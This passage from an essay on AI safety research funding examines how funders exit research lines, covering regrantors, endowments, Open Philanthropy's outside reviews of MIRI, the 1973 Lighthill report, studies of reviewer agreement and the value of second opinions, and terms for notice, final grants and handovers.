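| FTX Future Fund regrantors | One exchange's founders | The fund | Yes, through its staff | Yes, and bankruptcy ended it |
| Manifund regrantors | Several donors | Manifund | No, the regrantors choose | By not paying for another cycle |
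| SFF | Tallinn, with Moskovitz from 2026 | The funders | Yes | Yes, until the end of a round |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors of any size | EA Funds | No | By not giving again |
| Lightcone Commons | Several funders | Habryka and the funders | Only with their own money | Yes, until they lock in their grants |

Every scheme depends on its funders choosing to keep giving. A funder could remove that dependence by endowing a legally independent regrantor with a large one-off gift. In the 2024 exchange, one participant suggested that Good Ventures do this. The regrantor could spend the money quickly and close, or spend a little each year, and if it funded something strange, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

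Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse, and he came to agree. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, through work unrelated to his funding. Many people in the city then blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, though he had not voted for him. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if nothing else produced a real variety of funders.

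Habryka agreed that critics would still blame the funder. He also disliked the idea of adding layers between a funder and its grants to hide the connection, because that damages trust. He still wanted the endowment because it would have created a funder that Good Ventures could not control. He said he had argued for one many times over the years, and that by 2024 he thought it was too late.

The Boudin case suggests that an endowment would not free Moskovitz from responsibility, which is what he had asked about. Habryka was asking whether an endowment would protect work that Moskovitz disliked, and it has a clear advantage there because the regrantor would still have its money after its founder changed his mind.

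Endowing a regrantor would be expensive, though. To replace the example line's missing $2.25 million every year from a 5% annual payout, an endowment would need $45 million. For that one line, this is 4.5% of what Manifund expects Coefficient to give in 2026. Nobody could easily correct the regrantor if its judgement failed, and it could also stop funding a line itself. A funder worried about these problems may give more to a scheme it can leave. Moskovitz never endowed a regrantor, but he put $29 million into SFF's 2026 main round.

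### Whether a few million dollars is enough

Most regrantors control too little money to replace a large funder. The example line loses $187,500 a month, and typical regrantor budgets would cover that loss for the following lengths of time.

| Source | Amount | How long it covers the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed Manifund budget | $50,000 | 8 days |
| Upper end of a typical Transformative AI Fund grant | $150,000 | 24 days |
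| Average grant in SFF's 2026 main round | $550,000 | 2.9 months |
| All grants by Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle | $2.0 million | 10.7 months |

For an established group, these grants are bridge funding. Three months of extra runway can help a lot if a larger funder is already considering the work, but very little otherwise. For groups already under consideration, Lightcone Commons lets a funder give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If the next round supports the same project, the first money allocated to it refills that budget. The same few hundred thousand dollars can then support one group after another while they wait, as long as the rounds keep approving them.

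Regrantors can do more for theoretical research because it is cheap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant for Sam Eisenstat's work on agent foundations drew on recommendations from two separate tracks, so it did not depend on a single supporter. The same round recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, who also work on the theory of agents. With grants of that size, a regrantor with $2 million a year could support several researchers and sustain a small line of research indefinitely. An interpretability laboratory with a large computing bill would use up the same budget in months, unless it first reduced its staff to the few people who could continue work on its main questions.

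## Second opinions and exit terms before a line is dropped

Regrantors can help a research line after its main funder has left, but it would be cheaper to catch a mistaken exit before it happens. One way is to get a second opinion on the line's merit from someone who didn't make the first decision and doesn't depend on whoever did. A funder that still wants to leave can choose how much notice to give, how much exit funding to provide and what to tell other funders.

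### Four ways to ask

The table sets out how a grantmaker could arrange each form of second opinion.

| Form | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside technical review | The grantmaker | Papers, results and plans | No |
| An advocate for continuing | The grantmaker, probably from its own staff | Everything the first investigator saw | No |
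| An appeal by the grantee | The grantmaker, from people outside the first decision | The reasons for refusal and the grantee's reply | It can force a fresh decision |
| A panel on which one strong supporter is enough | The funder | The same material as the other members | Yes, up to the budget that the supporter controls |

An advocate's verdict is uninformative, because the advocate would have argued for continuing the line regardless of its merit. The investigator may still learn something new from the advocate's arguments. An appeal only works if the grantee knows why the funder decided against it. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who says he got no specific criticism from funders, would have had little to appeal against. SFF's process is close to the single-supporter panel, although its funders can still refuse to pay.

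### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published a detailed account of an outside review done while it was deciding how large a new grant to give MIRI, which then worked mainly on agent foundations. Few people were qualified to judge that work, and a funder considering whether to stop supporting it would have faced the same difficulty.

MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra researcher might contribute and partly to avoid a conflict of interest, because its adviser Paul Christiano might have worked on MIRI's older papers. Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the five papers, with two of them reading each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer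 science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The academics helped judge how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers also considered whether the work would reduce the risks from AI if it succeeded.

Most reviewers thought the papers were technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper stood out as difficult work that few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind current AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

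MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were almost no evidence either way. Open Philanthropy saw no better method of evaluation, but it called its view of the agenda's value particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisers. He may have understood the work better than the others, or just been more committed to the subject.

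Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. It admitted that one could argue for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and it picked the amount it thought would best signal its attitude. It wanted to hedge against the possibility that it was mistaken, to keep some researchers in the field who expected standard methods to go wrong, and to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem. It also thought it owed MIRI something for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

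MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that a main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was an outside machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Logical induction was the only result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The new grant provided $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

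On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

A funder that acts on one enthusiastic review has to consider how many reviewers it asked. Open Philanthropy consulted 12 advisers and academics in 2016 and one more reviewer in 2017. If 10% of qualified reviewers would praise even a worthless theory, the chance of at least one such review from 13 people would be 75%. Open Philanthropy had better grounds than this, since it had found nobody else of comparable standing who was as excited. It also said that it would not generally make such a grant on the basis of one review.

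In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years on a committee's recommendation, bringing the total for the three grants to about $6.9 million. Later events don't settle who was right. When MIRI ended its agent foundations team in 2024, its leaders thought the results would come too late. This is close to what the advisers had said about timing in 2016, but it is little evidence about the quality of the mathematics.

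### The Lighthill report

A review can have a much larger effect when one public body funds most of the research in a field. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of research in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who had never worked on AI, for an independent view. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that the council said it chose an outsider to avoid bias.

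Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found Lighthill's expenses claim, for 39 full days at £12.60 a day. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which makes the report less independent than it appeared.

The council published the survey early in 1973 with comments from four researchers (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between the two, which he identified mainly with building general-purpose robots. He saw respectable progress in A and C but very little in B, and he doubted that there was a good case for funding B at all. He thought that without B, AI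 would split up and its parts would join neighbouring subjects.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B stood for basic research. Its aim was to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, which he thought was a valid scientific question in its own right. He also argued that Lighthill had the flow of ideas backwards, because researchers in B had developed most of the programming languages and concepts that people in A and C were using. Since Lighthill had not said clearly who belonged in B, a council that followed his advice would not know whose funding to cut.

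Sutherland thought Lighthill's one serious argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has to search through every possible sequence of steps, the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Sutherland answered that AI researchers had known this for years, and that finding good shortcuts was one of their aims.

Of the other three commenters, only Donald Michie, who directed the Edinburgh department, opposed Lighthill. He defended the department's work and asked for more money. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with Lighthill. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, who valued AI mainly as a way to understand the human mind. He and Michie were already at odds, and members of their department had been competing with one another for computer time.

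The report badly damaged basic AI research in Britain. Bushell writes that funding for this research dried up quickly, and the introduction to the reprinted exchange describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. AI research continued on a smaller scale until a review meeting in September 1982 led to a large new government programme. That October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill responded that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to move Michie aside.

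In some ways the council had been careful. It chose an outsider and printed opposing views before deciding on future support. The BBC also broadcast a debate between Lighthill and three of his critics. Lighthill listed about 50 people, including leading American researchers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, although Michie complained for years that Lighthill had consulted too few experts, especially abroad.

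McCarthy points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers, so readers could not check his reading of them. The council also removed all of Lighthill's comments on particular British projects before publication, so the four researchers who replied in print could not correct what he had said about their own work. All four were on his list of people consulted, so the council had added no one whose views he hadn't already heard.

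Lighthill called his report a highly personal view from a lay person, and he told the council to compare it with specialist reports and other informed opinions before deciding. His forecast ran only to the end of the twentieth century, so the general-purpose AI of the 2020s doesn't refute it. As with the ALPAC report on machine translation, much of the harm came from the weight that funders and other scientists gave to one opinion. British researchers in category B also had no second funder of similar size that Sutherland's reply might have persuaded.

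### How often reviewers agree

A second opinion on a research line is useful only if reviewers do better than guessing. Nobody can check this directly, because the value of the work may not be clear for decades, so most studies measure how much reviewers agree with each other. If two qualified reviewers often disagree, at least one of them must often be wrong.

The closest evidence in AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the study, which recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

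Baig and colleagues found that one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only among judgements held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, with only about 70 of these comparisons at each stage. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

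To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with the confident researcher's preference on 77% of these pairs, and on 83% of the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% therefore applies to choices that already looked clear to at least one researcher. A funder is more likely to want help with a line of research that looks doubtful, where agreement may be much nearer to 53%.

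The schedule gave reviewers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. A reviewer with several days and a group's full record might do better.

AI models can't yet take over the job of comparing proposals. The best one that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range of chance. Models tended to reward a proposal for answering the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. Changing the order of the two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that answered different questions, so the gap between the models and the labels may close.

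Reviewers disagree a great deal in older fields too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would have disagreed on only about 35% even if each had accepted 22.5% at random. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions and got a similar result.

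Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 programme, later compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for exit decisions, where a funder mainly needs to recognise weak work.

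Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review panels of the US National Institutes of Health and had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 real grant applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. A project's rating depended more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the reviewers were comparing strong applications. They might have agreed more often if the set had included some weak ones.

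A research line up for renewal should be easier to judge than a proposal because it has results, but these may help less than expected. The experts in the MIRI reviews had finished papers to assess and still reached different conclusions.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose that 30% of the lines a funder has marked for ending deserve to continue, and that an independent reviewer gives the right answer 77% of the time. The 77% comes from the TASTE estimate and serves only as an illustration, since agreeing about clear pairs of proposals is a different task. If p is the share of marked lines that deserve to continue and a is the reviewer's accuracy, then after the reviewer says "continue" the chance that a line deserves it is:

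P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

With these numbers it rises from 30% to 59%. If the reviewer says "stop", it falls to 11%.

Of 100 lines marked to be dropped, the reviewer would keep 23 of the 30 good ones and 16 of the 70 weak ones. The table uses the invented costs from earlier ($6 million to rebuild a team after a mistaken stop and $3 million for a wasted year) and assumes the funder follows the advice. It excludes the cost of the review.

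| Second opinion | Good lines saved, of 30 | Weak lines kept, of 70 | Average loss per line, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| One independent reviewer, right 77% of the time | 23.1 | 16.1 | 0.90 |
| One independent reviewer, right 60% of the time | 18.0 | 28.0 | 1.56 |
| One reviewer who repeats the first verdict half the time and is otherwise right 77% of the time | 11.6 | 8.1 | 1.35 |
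| Three independent reviewers at 77%, majority decides | 26.0 | 9.4 | 0.52 |
| Three independent reviewers at 77%, one supporter is enough | 29.6 | 38.0 | 1.16 |

The independent reviewer halves the loss. A reviewer as accurate as the best AI model on TASTE reduces it by only 13%. Below about 54% accuracy, the advice is useless, because even after a "continue" the chance that the line is good stays below the one third needed to make another year worth paying for. The 53% agreement before discussion in TASTE would fall just below that 54% threshold.

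Shared errors are harder to notice than low accuracy. The reviewer in the fourth row, who repeats the funder's verdict half the time, judges 73.5% of the marked lines correctly, nearly as many as the independent reviewer. But someone who always agreed with the funder would be correct on 70%, because most marked lines are weak. The fourth-row reviewer saves only half as many good lines as the independent reviewer. A "stop" from this reviewer is also much less reassuring, because it leaves a 23% chance that the line was good, compared with 11% for the independent reviewer.

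An independent reviewer therefore needs more than a different employer. If the reviewer has heard the funder's verdict, relies on the same adviser or holds the same forecast of AI progress, the reviewer and the funder will tend to make the same mistakes. A funder can at least withhold its own conclusion until the reviewer has written one, just as the TASTE reviewers wrote theirs before they talked.

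A panel on which any supporter can save a research line does worse here than a single reviewer, because it keeps more than half of the weak lines. The rule should require more than mild approval. The TASTE results give some reason to count only strong support, since judgements held with strong confidence after discussion were the only ones that other researchers clearly shared.

### Delay, cost and reviewers with a stake

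If a review lasts two months and the funder stops paying meanwhile, the group on the $3 million line from the earlier example uses up a quarter of its eight-month runway. The funder can avoid this by continuing to pay, which would cost $375,000, or by starting the review before the last grant ends. If the review itself costs another $100,000, the total is $475,000. That is well below the $0.9 million that the independent reviewer saves on average, but more than the $0.45 million saved by the reviewer who repeats the first verdict half the time.

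Staff time may be scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI took at least 100 hours of one programme officer's time, and MIRI spent several times as long on it as a charity normally would on such a process. A grantmaker that is already late with renewals can't do this for every grant. Reviews of smaller projects also save less. If a project costs $150,000 a year and everything else stays in proportion, an independent review saves about $45,000, which justifies only a day or two of reading by one expert. Full reviews make most sense for lines that are expensive or hard to rebuild, and for those on which the funder is close to undecided.

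Experts also have a stake in the decision. People who have spent years on a subject tend to believe in it, and most of them hope for grants. An expert can also have an interest in closing a line if the money would otherwise go to a rival group. At Edinburgh, Michie and Longuet-Higgins worked in the same department and gave the council opposite advice, each in favour of the kind of research he did. An outsider such as Lighthill avoids these loyalties but may misjudge the work.

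Funders can limit the problem by asking different people different questions. Specialists can judge whether the results are correct and what another year would probably produce. Someone with no stake in the subject can then compare that with other uses of the money. Open Philanthropy did part of this when it asked the academics about MIRI's progress and left the question of relevance to its advisers and staff. It also published anonymised reviews of the finished papers, so readers could check how fairly it had summarised the reviews.

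Commissioning a review doesn't take away donors' right to choose what they fund, because they can read it and still leave. A public body has a stronger duty to explain itself, because it spends other people's money and researchers may have nowhere else to apply. Philanthropic funders come closer to having that duty when they supply most of a field's money, and they might reasonably promise to answer the review in writing, even if they don't promise to follow it.

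### When merit is not the reason

A review of merit can't reverse an exit that had little to do with merit. FTX's funding ended because its fortune collapsed, which no expert review could have changed. Good Ventures said in 2024 that its decision did not reflect the value of its grantees' work, so a favorable review of research on digital minds would not have addressed its reasons. A second opinion might have mattered more at ARIA or MIRI, whose decisions rested partly on forecasts that another expert could have challenged.

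A favourable review can still help a group whose funder is leaving for other reasons, because the group can show it to the next funder. The departing funder is well placed to pay for the review because it has the reports from earlier years and, once it has decided to leave, less reason to want a particular answer.

### Notice and final grants

If a funder tells a group a year before its last grant ends that the grant won't be renewed, the group has a year to look for other money, and the funder pays nothing extra. Some employees may leave as soon as they hear, but people in the NIH laboratories left while they waited for a decision, so withholding the news doesn't necessarily keep them.

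A funder can also give conditional notice. In 2016 Open Philanthropy told MIRI that it would probably renew the grant once and then reassess the work in more depth after two years. It listed what could justify further support, including a clearer case for the relevance of agent foundations or impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning research, and said it was unlikely to keep renewing without a stronger case. With this notice, a grantee can start looking for other donors well before a refusal and can dispute the funder's criteria while there is still time to change them.

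A final one-year grant at the old level costs the departing funder $2.25 million and extends the example line's runway from eight months to 20. That covers the 17 months that a group dropped in May might wait for an answer from SFF. If the funder lets the group spread the money over a longer period, and the group immediately cuts its spending by a third, the grant and the reserves together last three years.

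The same $2.25 million could pay for better work elsewhere, so the case for a final grant depends on what the group would do with the extra time. The case is strong when a replacement funder is likely or an experiment needs a few more months. If everyone agrees that the line of research has failed, a smaller payment could instead cover redundancy pay and organizing the data and code for later researchers. A funder that leaves because it thinks the research is dangerous has little reason to keep funding it.

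Most evidence on what works comes from evaluations of single exits, such as the MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security. Nobody can observe how the same groups would have fared with less notice.

### Reasons, lists and handovers

When a funder leaves, other funders need to know why. Otherwise they have to guess from the size or absence of a grant. Open Philanthropy set its grant to MIRI at $500,000 partly as a signal, but it also published several thousand words about its doubts and its reasons for giving anyway. Donors could therefore see exactly where they disagreed with the advisers. MIRI's staff read the account before publication, and MIRI published its own comments on the reviews.

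Publishing criticism can hurt a grantee, and a funder that expects a public argument may prefer to say nothing. A short statement would still help. The funder could say whether it had run out of money, changed its priorities, disliked the subject or lost confidence in the results, and give details only with the grantee's consent. If its priorities had changed, saying so would protect the grantee from the suspicion that its work was bad.

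A funder that drops a whole area can publicly name it without discussing any single grantee. Good Ventures didn't name the areas it dropped in 2024, and one reader of its announcement pointed out that small donors and people planning new organisations needed a list of them as much as other funders did.

A funder can also pass an area to another organisation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its programme for university groups and handed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, which supports people entering the field. It said it still thought the groups' work was extremely valuable, but it wanted to move small grants elsewhere where it could, and it expected Kairos to give the organisers more active help than its own staff had. After an announcement like this, other donors are unlikely to mistake a change of administrator for a judgement on the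 groups.

Open Philanthropy gave its criminal justice programme a more generous handover. In 2021, having come to believe that some of its other causes did more good per dollar, it turned the programme into an independent organisation called Just Impact and gave it $50 million over three and a half years. The specialists who had chosen the grants moved with it. This left the decision with people who still believed in the work, and they were free to raise money from other donors and had time to find out whether any would support it. Replacing the departing funder's share of the $3 million-a-year research line for three and a half years would cost about $7.9 million.

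A funder can hand over a line of work only if someone is ready to take it on. Open Philanthropy said that until Kairos it had seen no clear candidate to fund university AI safety groups. MIRI's agent foundations team also had no suitable organisation to join when it left. A funder considering leaving a small line could spend part of its final grant on building such an organisation while the researchers are still employed.
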